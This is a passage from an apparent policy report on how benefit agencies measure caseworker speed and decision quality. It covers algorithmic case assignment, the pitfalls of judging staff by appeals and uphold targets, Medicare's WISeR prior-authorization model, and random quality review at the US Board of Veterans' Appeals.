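An agency can also try to speed up work by changing who gets each file and when it is due. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) tested both changes at OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency, in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*. OEFA's analysts prepare charges and fines against companies, and a case lapses if they do not finish within nine months of notifying the company, or twelve with an extension. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog and had hired dozens of temporary analysts.

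The experiment covered 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. An algorithm drew up the case lists for 56 analysts, chosen at random, using each case's complexity, its deadline and the expected time for each stage. Managers drew up the lists for the other 39. Separately, the researchers chose at random which cases would show a suggested completion date, except that some analysts in the algorithm group saw one on every case. Missing these dates had no consequences for analysts.

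Analysts finished about 40 percent of all cases by the end of the year. Analysts whose lists came from the algorithm were about 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case on time than those whose lists came from managers. A suggested date raised the chance of finishing on time by about 4 points. Both estimates are uncertain, because they are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and only after the researchers adjusted for differences between analysts and cases.

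The algorithm apparently did worse because it spread work evenly without accounting for analysts' strengths. Managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, a pattern that almost disappeared under the algorithm. The loss in completed cases came mainly from the complex ones. An agency makes a similar mistake when it sets a quota that counts all files equally, because 20 difficult files take more work than 20 simple ones.

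Faster completion did not seem to reduce quality. Ferreira and Cermeño León found no detectable change in fines, in how often companies appealed, or in how fines changed on appeal. But small losses of quality could have gone unnoticed, because these outcomes exist only for cases that got that far, and the researchers could not obtain a fourth measure they had planned to use, the number of corrections to analysts' work.

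The suggested dates helped mainly when a manager had chosen the cases. Part of the effect may be that analysts took up dated cases before undated ones, which would change the order of the queue but not its length. Even so, a date without a penalty is gentler than a quota. At the housing allowance agency, it could remind a caseworker that a file has been open for three weeks without penalizing her for a long review.

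### When a prediction becomes a yardstick

Software can change how managers judge staff even if nobody sets a target. The public employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg had an algorithm predict how long each newly registered jobseeker would be out of work, because it wanted caseworkers to give early help to people at risk of long unemployment. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses an experiment from 2013 and 2014 in which 86 caseworkers saw the prediction for a random half of 3,183 jobseekers.

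Caseworkers did the opposite of what the service intended. Showing them the prediction raised the chance of a second meeting within 30 days by about 6 percentage points for jobseekers predicted to be unemployed for 90 days or less. These jobseekers were also more likely to have found work within three months. Caseworkers did not hold more early meetings with people predicted to be out of work for long.

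The predictions explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own guesses explained 3.3 percent. If caseworkers had used the predictions only as information, they would have had little reason to rearrange their work around them.

Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers were protecting their reputations. Supervisors in Switzerland regularly discuss results with their staff. If a jobseeker is still unemployed after six months, a supervisor cannot easily tell whether the caseworker did too little or the case was hard. The caseworker seems to be at fault if the prediction was 60 days of unemployment, but she can use a prediction of 300 days to excuse the result.

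In a simple form of their model, a caseworker expects a jobseeker to need *b* days without extra help, and can cut this time by a share *e* through her own effort. If her supervisor uses the prediction of *p* days as the benchmark, she avoids blame when *b*(1 − *e*) is no more than *p*. The effort she needs is therefore

*e* = 1 − *p*/*b*.

If a caseworker expects a search to take 100 days, she has to shorten it by 20 percent to match a prediction of 80 days and by 40 percent to match a prediction of 60. But if she expects 300 days and the algorithm predicts 60, she would have to shorten it by 80 percent, and she may decide that the effort is pointless. This fits the data, in which caseworkers responded most when both they and the algorithm expected a short search.

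Caseworkers held more early meetings with promising jobseekers only when they saw a prediction. If the more familiar explanation were right, and caseworkers simply preferred easy cases because these make their results look good, they should also have done this without a prediction, using their own judgement of who was promising. This makes Arni and Körtner's account more plausible, but they did not observe how supervisors used the predictions, so the blame remains an assumption.

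The same thing could happen at the housing allowance agency if the software estimated how long each file should take. Suppose it marks the mother's file as a simple denial that should take 10 minutes. The caseworker needs 60, so to her manager she looks six times slower than expected. The estimate is wrong for the same reason as the recommendation. Caseworkers would look slowest on the files where they had caught the software's mistakes.

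### How much speed can a review bear?

No study described here raised a quota and then measured how well caseworkers reviewed an algorithm's recommendations. The case against quotas is based on Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, the time an override takes and what VA staff say. These suggest that pressure for speed does the most harm where accepting a recommendation is much quicker than checking it and caseworkers are unlikely to have to deal with their mistakes later. Agencies can still speed up work without reducing checking. If the screen shows the payslip next to the wage record, a caseworker can close the file sooner and is more likely to notice any difference between them.

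Slow decisions also harm applicants, because a family that waits two months for food assistance goes without it in the meantime, just as it would after a wrong denial. Texas had a backlog of 0.8 to 1.2 million cases for much of 2021 and 2022, and in half the months of 2022 it decided fewer than two-thirds of new SNAP applications on time. James estimates that if the slowest quarter of managers had matched those at the 75th percentile, the state would have decided about 1.5 million more cases between 2018 and 2023, more than the whole backlog.

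If the housing allowance agency dropped its quota and its caseworkers spent an extra 40 minutes correcting each wrong denial, without saving time elsewhere, they would complete about 8,800 applications a month instead of 10,000. After six months, about 7,000 people would be waiting, about 4,900 of them eligible. But about 530 eligible families a month would no longer be wrongly denied the allowance. The agency could avoid the queue by adding 400 hours of work a month, equivalent to between three and four more caseworkers. If it hires nobody, it has to choose between errors and delay, and keeping the quota means accepting the errors without anyone having to defend that choice.

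The agency can at least stop penalising overrides. It could count a long review as three files, since it takes about three times as long (58 minutes rather than 18). The credit should be the same whether the caseworker overrides or accepts the recommendation, because a bonus for overrides alone would encourage bad ones. Some staff might stretch easy files for the extra credit, so the agency would have to check a few of them. It could also give the long reviews to experienced caseworkers who have no daily target. This follows Holmström and Milgrom's advice to separate the two kinds of work, as well as the practice of the Peruvian managers.

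The agency also needs a better measure of timeliness than the number of files closed. It could measure the time from a person's first application through any appeal or new application for the same benefit. If the mother applied in March, was wrongly denied in April and got her allowance in July after applying again, the report would show one family that waited four months, whereas the present count shows two cases closed on time.

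## What happens when caseworkers are judged by appeals?

If the mother appeals her denial and wins, the agency has evidence from outside the office that the decision was wrong, which a count of closed files can't provide. Judging caseworkers by appeals gives them a reason to get a denial right, even if they have to spend an hour on a phone call and a receipt.

An applicant has a strong reason to challenge a wrong denial, and she often knows facts missing from the file, such as what she pays a childminder. The hearing officer has no stake in how many files the office closes. The agency also pays for a second review only when someone disputes the first decision. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, accepts that appeal outcomes are easy to observe and matter to officials, who presumably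 dislike being overturned. It suggests using appeals to find the officials, issues or types of case that cause an unusual number of reversals. But it advises against making appeals the only measure of quality, because appealed decisions are a biased sample of all decisions.

### Three measures of the same appeals

The *appeal rate* is the share of denials that applicants challenge. The *overturn rate* is the share of decided appeals in which the hearing officer changes the decision. Multiplying the two rates gives the number of *overturned decisions per denial*, which looks the most like an error rate of the three measures.

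How many denials hearing officers overturn depends on how many are wrong, who appeals and who wins:

*expected overturned denials = sum over groups of (wrong denials × chance of appeal × chance of success) + (right denials × chance of appeal × chance of success).*

Suppose the housing allowance agency's caseworkers follow every recommendation, and as a result 600 of its 3,000 denials a month are wrong. Half of the wrong denials go to applicants born in the country, who appeal 30 percent of the time, and half to applicants born abroad, who appeal 10 percent of the time, perhaps because they find the notice harder to read. Hearing officers decide most, but not all, appeals correctly.

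| | Denials | Share appealed | Appeals | Share of appeals that succeed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, born in the country | 300 | 30 percent | 90 | 90 percent | 81 |
| Wrong, born abroad | 300 | 10 percent | 30 | 90 percent | 27 |
| Right | 2,400 | 5 percent | 120 | 10 percent | 12 |
| Total | 3,000 | 8 percent | 240 | 50 percent | 120 |

Hearing officers overturn 4 percent of denials, although 20 percent are wrong. People born abroad and people born in the country receive equal numbers of wrong denials, but the reversals make wrong denials look a third as common among people born abroad. The reversals include none of the 600 wrong approvals, because people who are approved for payments do not appeal.

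The overturn rate of 50 percent is no better as an estimate of error. Suppose a clearer notice persuades half of the people who would have appealed correct denials not to do so. There are now 180 appeals and 114 reversals. The agency's decisions seem better because the appeal rate has fallen from 8 to 6 percent, and worse because the overturn rate has risen from 50 to 63 percent, but they haven't changed.

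There are also too few appeals to rank individual caseworkers each month. The 25 caseworkers would each average about five overturned denials a month. Even if all were equally careful, about one would have nine or more by chance, and another would have one or none. Differences over a year would be more reliable, but a caseworker whose applicants rarely appeal would still look better than her colleagues.

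### What the measure rewards

Better review lowers the share of denials overturned on appeal. If caseworkers corrected half of the wrong denials in each group, hearing officers would overturn 66 of the 2,700 remaining denials, or 2.4 percent. But caseworkers could also lower that share without making better decisions.

Caseworkers judged by appeals can reduce them by approving doubtful applications. For example, they might approve 500 applicants whom the software recommends denying, including 200 eligible people born in the country and 300 ineligible people. They can also shift mistakes onto people who are unlikely to appeal. They might correct 150 wrong denials of applicants born in the country but deny 150 more eligible applicants born abroad, because those files take longer to read.

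| | Wrong denials, born in the country | Wrong denials, born abroad | Wrong approvals | Share of denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 300 | 300 | 600 | 4.0 percent |
| Approve 500 doubtful cases | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2.6 percent |
| Shift errors to people who seldom appeal | 150 | 450 | 600 | 3.1 percent |

Approving the doubtful cases raises total errors from 1,200 to 1,300 but improves the appeals figure by more than a third. Shifting errors between groups leaves the total unchanged but, if the groups are the same size, makes an eligible applicant born abroad three times as likely to lose the allowance by mistake.

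A moderate penalty for reversals could encourage careful checking for applicants born in the country and hardly any for those born abroad, even if no caseworker plans this. If the applicant was born in the country, a wrong denial has a 27 percent chance of being reversed (30 percent × 90 percent), so the extra 40 minutes for a correction are worth the caseworker's time if she minds a reversal as much as about two and a half hours of extra work. For an applicant born abroad, the chance is 9 percent, and she would have to mind a reversal as much as about seven and a half hours of extra work.

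The measure also affects the two kinds of override differently. A caseworker who overrides a recommended denial removes the risk of an appeal, whether or not the override corrects an error, because the applicant is approved. If she overrides a recommended approval, the applicant can appeal. A caseworker who notices a second payslip in a file marked for approval therefore takes on extra work and a small risk by acting on it, and she gets no credit for either when she is judged by appeals.

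### Prendergast's model of complaints

In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, the economist Canice Prendergast (2003) builds a theory of public agencies on this asymmetry. The theory starts from the observation that we use bureaucracies where we cannot trust people to choose for themselves. An applicant for a benefit would normally like to receive it whether or not she qualifies, yet agencies rely heavily on applicants' complaints to find out whether officials are doing their jobs.

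*Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (Chicago Booth, 2005) explains that a guilty suspect does not report the police officer who failed to arrest him. As a result, investigators look in the wrong places, because half of the mistakes produce no complaint. Officials also learn that they can avoid trouble by giving people what they ask for.

A simple calculation shows how this would affect a doubtful housing allowance file. Suppose the caseworker thinks there is a probability *p* that the applicant is eligible, and she dislikes a wrong denial and a wrong approval equally. Without appeals, she approves if *p* is more than 50 percent. Now suppose that a reversal adds a penalty *F* times as large as her dislike of an ordinary mistake, and that a wrong denial has a chance *r* of ending in a reversal. Approving has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and denying has an expected cost of *p*(1 + *Fr*).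 Ignoring the small chance that a hearing officer overturns a right denial, she approves if

*p* > 1/(2 + *Fr*).

If *F* is 2, the caseworker will approve an applicant born in the country who is at least 39 percent likely to be eligible. For an applicant born abroad, the threshold is 46 percent. She is lenient towards both, but more so towards the applicant born in the country, who is more likely to appeal.

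Prendergast shows that an agency whose staff give in too easily has reason to respond in ways that look like bad management. It may ignore some legitimate complaints, monitor staff more where monitoring is not needed, delay decisions too long, and bias its oversight against the people it serves. He calls these responses efficient because, in the model, they are the best the agency can do while its staff fear complaints. If the housing agency dismissed some justified appeals, for example, caseworkers would have less to fear from refusing an ineligible applicant, but some eligible parents' wrongful refusals would stand.

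These predictions come from a model and depend on what officials fear. The staff who ran Robodebt faced many complaints and some tribunal defeats, but the department's leaders wanted the savings and kept issuing debts. If managers punish overspending more severely than reversals, caseworkers may deny too many doubtful applications instead of too few. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* summarises a related argument by the economist Clare Leaver that officials worried about their careers may distort decisions to avoid visible public criticism. In some places, the loudest criticism comes from people who think benefits are too easy to get.

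Prendergast (2002) argues in *Consumers and Agency Problems* that complaints are more useful when the person complaining wants the same thing as the agency. When their aims differ, as he says they do for many public benefits, complaints can make decisions worse. With the housing allowance, the mother wants the agency to apply its rules correctly, while an applicant who earns €3,000 would like it to make a mistake. Both can file the same appeal form, and only the hearing officer's decision distinguishes them, which is a good reason to judge caseworkers by overturned decisions rather than by the number of appeals.

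### Who appeals, and how long it takes

The evidence that appealed decisions are an unrepresentative sample is stronger than the evidence for Prendergast's predictions. Ho and colleagues note that people choose appeals they expect to win, that many have no representative or cannot afford the process, and that in many programmes only people who were refused can appeal. In immigration cases, detention affects whether someone appeals, however flawed the decision.

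A lack of appeals is weak evidence that decisions are right. Ho and colleagues cite research on the US Board of Veterans' Appeals that found many errors in decisions nobody appealed, at a rate indistinguishable from the rate among all decisions.

Appeals can also take years. Even if the housing agency's hearings took only eight months, the caseworker who denied the mother would have decided about 3,200 more files before learning the result. She might not remember the case, and would have to reread the file to understand what went wrong. Meanwhile, the faulty nursery rule would have produced another 800 wrong recommendations.

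By the early 2000s, the US Social Security Administration (SSA) had found that returning cases to its judges did not by itself significantly change how they decided. These administrative law judges hear disability claims, and the agency's appeals body can return, or "remand", a case to the judge who decided it, but the remand reaches only that judge. The agency also found that the reasons for remands stayed largely the same over time.

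The agency later built a web tool that shows each judge whether any of their decisions have been remanded and suggests training on the issue involved. One hearing office regularly circulated a summary of court rulings on its cases, and many staff reported that it improved their decisions, although such reports don't measure accuracy. Unlike remands alone, the tool and the summary show the cause of a reversal to people who are likely to encounter it again.

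### The UK's 80 percent measure

Someone who disputes a decision by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions usually has to ask the department for a "mandatory reconsideration" before going to a tribunal. In 2017, in reply to a freedom of information request, the department disclosed that it monitored whether staff cleared 90 percent of these requests on time and whether they upheld 80 percent of the original decisions.

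Disability Rights UK's *DWP has 80% targets for refusing benefit reconsiderations* (2017) called the second measure a target to refuse people, and reported that staff had refused 87.5 percent of requests in the year to March 2017. The department denied that the measure was a target. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2018), the minister Baroness Buscombe said the figure only helped the department see where the quality of initial decisions was too low.

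A high share of upheld decisions can mean that caseworkers decide well or that reviewers miss their errors. Suppose that in one office 20 percent of disputed decisions are wrong and reviewers correct all of them, while in another 40 percent are wrong and reviewers correct half. Both offices uphold 80 percent. The first has better initial decisions and better reviewers, but a manager who sees only the share upheld cannot know this. Caseworkers can raise the share by making better initial decisions, but reviewers can also raise it by approving whatever the caseworker decided. Reading the original decision and agreeing with it is also the quickest way for a reviewer to clear a request on time.

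Parliament's Work and Pensions Committee objected that such a measure conflicted with a duty to find and correct mistakes. According to its statement in Disability Rights UK's *Victory for claimants as Government agrees to reform PIP & ESA process*, the committee had heard of "pressure to turn out numbers" and of reviewers who rubber-stamped decisions. The department abandoned the measure in January 2018 because, the minister said, it had caused confusion.

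Nobody has shown that the measure made reviewers uphold wrong decisions. Staff upheld 81.9 percent of decisions between April and October 2017, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. That was lower than in the previous year, although the measure was still in use. Publicity may have made reviewers more generous, or the mix of cases may have changed. The arguments against the measure are based on claimants' accounts and the incentive it could create, which was reason enough to drop it. An agency can measure the quality of first decisions without setting a target for the people who review them.

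Tribunal appeals, a later stage of the process, suggest that problems remain. In May 2025 the MP Robin Swann told Parliament that more than 70 percent of appeals about Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, had succeeded, according to Westminster Brief's *Personal Independence Payment Assessments*. These appellants had lost at reconsideration and still thought it worth appealing, so their success rate does not apply to everyone who was refused. In September 2026 the Timms Review (2026) of the same benefit proposed that assessors and officials use lessons from reconsiderations and appeals in their decisions.

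### Judges with a reversal standard

In 2018 the US immigration courts began requiring judges to complete 700 cases a year and keep the share of their decisions sent back on appeal below 15 percent to get a satisfactory rating. In theory, the limit on returned decisions protected people from judges who rushed to meet the quota. The courts suspended both standards in 2021.

David Hausman's *The Failure of Immigration Appeals* (2016), which Ho and colleagues cite, gives a reason to doubt that it would. Hausman found that the judges who ordered deportation most often were not reversed more often than lenient ones. Harsh judges tended to decide before an immigrant had found a lawyer or applied for permission to stay, and people in that position rarely appealed. Such a judge could do well on both standards, since a short hearing without a lawyer counts as a completed case and seldom leads to a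 remand. The study predates the standards, so it shows a flaw in the measure but not how judges responded to it.

Carl Minzner's *Judicial Disciplinary Systems for Incorrectly Decided Cases* (2009) describes rules under which Chinese judges could lose pay or face discipline when a higher court reversed their judgments. Judges protected themselves by asking the higher court how to rule before they decided a case. If the losing party then appeals, the case goes to a court that has already given its view, so the appeal no longer provides an independent judgment and the reversal rate falls for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

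A caseworker could do the same by informally asking a hearing officer about a difficult file. The advice might well improve her decision, but the hearing officer would then already know the case if the applicant appealed. If the housing agency wants caseworkers to get advice, the advice should come from someone who will not hear appeals.

### When few people appeal and most of them win

US health insurers publish unusually complete figures on appeals. Many require prior authorization, so a doctor must get the insurer's approval before a treatment. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that the government funds for older and disabled people. In 2024 they refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part, or 7.7 percent, according to AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization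 Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those appealed.

The appeal figures don't show how many refusals were wrong, because nobody looked again at the 88.5 percent that were not appealed. People still quote the share of appeals that succeed as proof that most refusals are wrong, and insurers could quote the low number of appeals as proof that most are right. Multiplying the two rates gives about 9 overturned decisions for every 100 refusals. If every reversal corrected an error and every refusal the insurer upheld was right, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 percent, if all the unappealed ones were right, to 98 percent, if all of them were wrong.

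Even the 9 percent is an uncertain measure of error. An insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor has sent a test result missing from the first request. Similarly, if the mother sends her missing receipt with her appeal, the hearing officer overturns a denial that followed from the documents on file, although a phone call from the caseworker would have prevented the denial. Agencies that judge staff by appeals should at least record whether a reversal rested on new evidence.

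*Where prior authorization stands*, from Becker's, gives newer figures from KFF for 2025, based on data that insurers had to publish by March 2026. Insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid plans, which cover people with low incomes, and 43 percent in the federal insurance marketplace. The fall in Medicare Advantage from about 81 percent may not be a real change, because the reporting rules are new. The lower Medicaid figure does not show that Medicaid insurers refuse more carefully, since their patients may have less help in choosing and preparing an appeal.

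#### Paying a company for refusals

In January 2026, traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, began testing a payment system that depends partly on appeals. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, private companies use AI and clinical reviewers to check requests for selected treatments in six states. A clinical reviewer must confirm every refusal.

Under Medicare's WISeR model, a company earns a share of the money Medicare saves when the company refuses a treatment, and nothing comparable when it approves one. According to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the company receives no payment for a refusal that is later overturned on appeal, or may have to pay the money back. It also pays to handle repeat requests, which doctors can submit without limit. CMS audits decisions, lowers payments to companies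 that are slow or inaccurate, and can end the contract of a company that performs badly.

A refusal of prior authorization does not carry a right of appeal. According to the National Law Review, the ordinary appeals process starts only after the doctor has provided the treatment anyway and submitted a claim, and Medicare has denied it. A doctor or patient therefore has to risk an unpaid bill before anyone independent examines the refusal, and if the patient goes without the treatment, there is no claim to appeal.

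Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company is paid for a refusal unless a claims appeal succeeds or the company approves a repeat request that the doctor submits within 120 days of the first decision. The company treats later requests as new. It therefore keeps its payment for the refusal if the patient gives up or the doctor resubmits too late.

Taking back the payment is a weak deterrent if few people appeal. If a company gains $100 from each wrong refusal and one in ten is later reversed, it keeps an average of $90 per wrong refusal. To remove that profit through appeals alone, CMS would have to charge at least $900 for each reversal on top of taking back the $100. In traditional Medicare, patients and doctors appealed only 6.4 percent of prior authorization refusals in 2022, according to KFF, though repeat requests may correct many more mistakes. CMS therefore has to rely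 mainly on audits and quality scores to deter wrong refusals.

This argument rests on the payment rules. The first evidence from practice comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, writes that about 1,000 pages of contracts, status reports and complaints show widespread delays and denials, and include reports of patient harm. Complaints do not show what share of refusals were wrong, for the same reasons that appeals do not, and nobody has yet separated the effect of the payment terms from that of the software or a hurried launch. In July 2026 the US Senate voted along party lines to reject an attempt to end the programme (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

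### Which remedy answers which defect?

Each defect of appeals has a different cause, and some have much better evidence than others.

| Defect | Evidence | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Some people with wrong denials rarely appeal | Documented in US immigration courts | Help with appeals, or automatic referral of some denials |
| Results come too late or reach only one person | Documented at the SSA | Group reversals by cause and report them to all staff |
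| Staff approve doubtful cases to avoid appeals | Predicted by Prendergast | Check approvals as well |
| Staff take less care over people who seldom appeal | Predicted from the incentive | Automatic referral of some denials |
| Reviewers lose their independence | Documented in Chinese courts, alleged in the UK | No uphold targets, and no advice from those who hear appeals |
| A company profits from refusals that nobody appeals | Follows from WISeR's payment rules, effect unmeasured | Audits, or penalties larger than the payment |

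An agency might first try to correct its figures for unequal access by giving more weight to reversals from groups that seldom appeal, but this is hard to do accurately. Suppose the housing agency's 2,400 correct denials are split equally between the two groups, so that each group has 1,500 denials, of which 300 are wrong. Applicants born in the country appeal 150 of their denials (10 percent) and win 87 of those appeals. Applicants born abroad appeal 90 (6 percent) and win 33. Dividing the reversals by the appeal rates gives an estimate of 870 wrong denials in the first group and 550 in the second, instead of 300 in each.

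The method fails because wrongly denied applicants are more likely to appeal than correctly denied ones, and the difference is larger among applicants born in the country. To adjust correctly, the agency would have to know how often wrongly denied applicants in each group appeal, which it can learn only by examining denials that nobody appealed.

Automatic referral does that directly. The agency picks a random tenth of its denials, 300 a month, and sends them to a hearing officer whether or not the applicant objects. About 60 would be wrong and 240 right. With the same success rates as before, hearing officers would overturn 54 of the wrong ones and 24 of the right ones, or 26 percent in total. The agency can correct this for the hearing officers' own mistakes if it knows how often they make them:

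*share of denials that are wrong = (26 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 20 percent.*

The two groups would have equal numbers of reversals, as they should. Caseworkers would also have less reason to take more care with people who are likely to appeal, since any denial might go to a hearing. At one hour per file, the referrals would take 300 hours of hearing officers' time a month.

Appeals are valuable partly because the applicant has decided to argue, which is not true of a referred case. If the mother does not know about the referral, she will not send the receipt, and the hearing officer may uphold the denial on the same incomplete file. To get the receipt, the hearing officer would have to contact her, which takes longer. Referral also does not address the 600 wrong approvals unless the agency refers a sample of approvals too, which would amount to a random quality review.

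## How can an agency measure decision quality without relying on appeals?

In a quality review, a second person takes a random sample of an agency's approvals and denials and decides each case again. Unlike appeals or the Texas miss rate, the results don't depend on what applicants do after the first decision.

### How a quality review works

Suppose the housing allowance agency's caseworkers follow every recommendation, and 1,200 of the 10,000 decisions a month (12 percent) are wrong as a result. The agency doesn't know this, so it draws 400 decisions at random. On average, the sample will include 280 approvals and 120 denials, with 24 errors in each group. At 18 minutes a file, deciding all 400 again takes 120 hours, or 4 percent of the caseworkers' monthly time.

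The agency may want to know more about its denials than 120 files can tell it. It could draw 200 approvals and 200 denials instead, which is called stratified sampling. The reviewers would then find about 17 wrong approvals and 40 wrong denials. Dividing these 57 errors by 400 would give 14 percent, which is too high because denials make up half of the sample but only 30 percent of the agency's decisions. The agency has to weight each error rate accordingly:

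*0.7 × 8.6 percent + 0.3 × 20 percent = 12 percent.*

Ho and colleagues warn that staff may take more care over the kinds of case they expect reviewers to pick, and less over the rest. An agency that checks only generous decisions also gives its staff a reason to refuse people. In the early 1980s the SSA ran a review that at first singled out judges especially inclined to grant benefits. Lawsuits and political opposition ended it.

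The reviewer gets the application and the original documents, but not the caseworker's decision or the software's recommendation. Reviewers will make mistakes too. If they decide 5 percent of files wrongly, and their mistakes are unrelated to the caseworkers', the two will disagree in about 63 of the 400 files. The reviewer will be wrong in more than a quarter of these disagreements, so a third person should settle them without knowing which decision was the caseworker's. In another two or three files, the caseworker and the reviewer will both be wrong, and the review will not detect the error.

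Ho and colleagues want reviewers who know the work, have the respect of the staff they review and are independent of them. These aims conflict, because an outsider is more independent but usually knows less about the work. Reviewers also need protected time. At the SSA, some reviewers found it hard to complete their reviews because they also had production targets.

The agency has to define in writing what counts as an error before anyone reviews a file. It should count wrong results, wrong amounts and faulty procedure separately, because a caseworker can reach the right result for the wrong reason, or reach it properly and send a notice that leaves the reason out. Thomas (2026), in *VA Disability Benefits*, testified that the VA's inspector general had found legal or procedural problems in almost all automated decisions and letters about benefits for deaths connected to military service.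 This doesn't mean that almost all the payments were wrong, because many of the problems concerned legally required notices, and a family can receive the right payment with a defective letter.

The housing allowance has one right answer for every application, but some benefits don't. According to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), the VA accepted that two equally competent people could often reach different decisions about a disability from the same evidence. A reviewer of such cases has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate, because she will replace the caseworker's judgement with her own if she is too strict and find hardly any errors if she is too lenient.

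The agency should then report results by group. Because the review establishes who was eligible, the agency can calculate each group's error rates and compare them fairly.

Finally, the agency gives the results to the people who made the decisions. Ho and colleagues recommend doing this quickly, including the support staff who prepared the file, and telling people when reviewers found nothing wrong. If the review happens before the notice goes out, the agency can still correct the decision. It then has to record the file as it was before the correction, or the sample will overstate the quality of the 9,600 decisions that nobody reviewed.

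### What 400 files can show

A sample gives an estimate, and its margin of error depends on the error rate *p* and the number of files *n*:

*margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).*

With a sample of 400 files and an error rate of 12 percent, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. About 95 out of 100 such samples would give an estimate within that margin of the true rate. This is precise enough for the agency to conclude that its error rate is nearer 12 percent than the 4 percent it would get by counting overturned denials.

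The margin of error is much wider when comparing groups within the sample. About 80 of the 400 files will come from eligible people whose names differ between registers, and about 200 from other eligible people. The true gap between the two groups' rates of wrong denial is 9 points, but the margin on an estimate from one month's sample is 8 to 9 points, which is barely enough to distinguish the gap from chance. Three months of samples would narrow the margin to about 5 points.

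If the agency divides the 400 files among its 25 caseworkers, each has 16, and the margin of error grows to about 16 percentage points. A caseworker with two errors in 16 files could plausibly have a true error rate anywhere from 2 to 38 percent. Even if all 25 were equally careful, about three would have no errors in a given month and another three would have four or more, so a manager who rewarded the first group and warned the second would be acting on chance differences.

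Reviewers would have to decide 400 of a caseworker's files again, her entire monthly workload, to estimate her error rate to within 3 points. The ordinary sample gives the agency 192 files per caseworker over a year, with a margin of error of about 5 points. That is enough to identify someone who gets a quarter of her files wrong, but not to rank a caseworker with an 11 percent error rate above one with 13 percent.

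### Fifteen years of review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

A large random sample does not guarantee a useful review. The Board of Veterans' Appeals reviewed a random sample of its own decisions for almost 15 years. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used the random selection as a natural experiment to test whether the review worked, with data on nearly 600,000 cases.

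The Board selected 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions, and a team of full-time attorneys read each one before the Board issued it. If they found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft. A veteran could appeal the final decision to a court, which often remands cases to the Board.

Because the Board chose drafts at random, the ones the attorneys read should have been no better or worse than the rest. If the memoranda had improved decisions, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, or the court should have sent fewer of them back. Neither happened appreciably, and the estimates were precise enough that a large effect is unlikely.

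The attorneys' corrections were supposed to improve the drafts they read, and apparently did not. The comparison could still have missed a benefit that spread to all cases, since judges may have written every draft more carefully because an attorney might read it, or applied the lesson of one memorandum to later decisions.

The likely reason is that the Board used the same review to produce a performance figure. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from a Stanford research institute, reports that for more than a decade the Board told Congress and the public that between 91 and 95 percent of its decisions were accurate. Each error an attorney recorded could help one veteran but lowered this figure. David Ames, who once ran the review office and co-wrote the study, said its attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

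The court remanded nearly three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the attorneys had judged free of error. That alone doesn't prove the accuracy figure wrong, since, according to the Board in 2023, veterans appeal fewer than 8 percent of its decisions.

Two other comparisons are more damaging. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion piece by two of the study's authors, says that the attorneys found defective reasoning only one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. Veterans were also about as likely to appeal a decision the attorneys had passed as one the attorneys had never read, so the attorneys' approval revealed very little about a decision. The Board later reported 94 percent accuracy for 2018, when it decided 62 percent more cases than in 2017.

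#### What the auditors found

*VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony given to Congress in November 2023, reports what the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal auditor, found at the Board. The Board's sample was large enough, at about 300 drafts a month, to give a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points over a year. The problem was how the Board counted errors. Its attorneys looked only for "undebatable" ones, and most of the team and its chief had to agree before an error was counted.

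By this standard, 91.9 percent of decisions under the Board's newer appeals process were free of error in the 2022 fiscal year, just under the target of 92 percent. From 2019 to 2022, the court sent back more than 80 percent of the cases that reached it, in whole or in part. About three-quarters of the recorded reasons for sending cases back were that the Board had not adequately explained its decision.

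The Board objected that the court reverses only one or two dozen of its decisions a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals, and that most remands follow an agreement between the parties rather than a judge's ruling. The objection is partly right, because a badly explained decision can still be correct. But court officials told GAO that in these agreements the VA generally acknowledges an error or a need for more information. A remand also makes the veteran wait for another decision.

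GAO also found more basic faults. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined. It did not record whether judges corrected the mistakes that attorneys pointed out, so four years after the experiment was published, it still did not know what its review had achieved.

According to the status notes in GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the Board involved a second official in the calculation from January 2024, and by June 2024 it required judges to say in writing whether they accepted the attorneys' feedback. GAO still listed all four of its recommendations as open in notes updated to October 2024. The Board rejected one of them, a study of whether its judges decide similar cases alike, because it feared this would threaten their independence. GAO had criticised the VA as early as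 2002 for not measuring consistency.

### How the SSA used its errors

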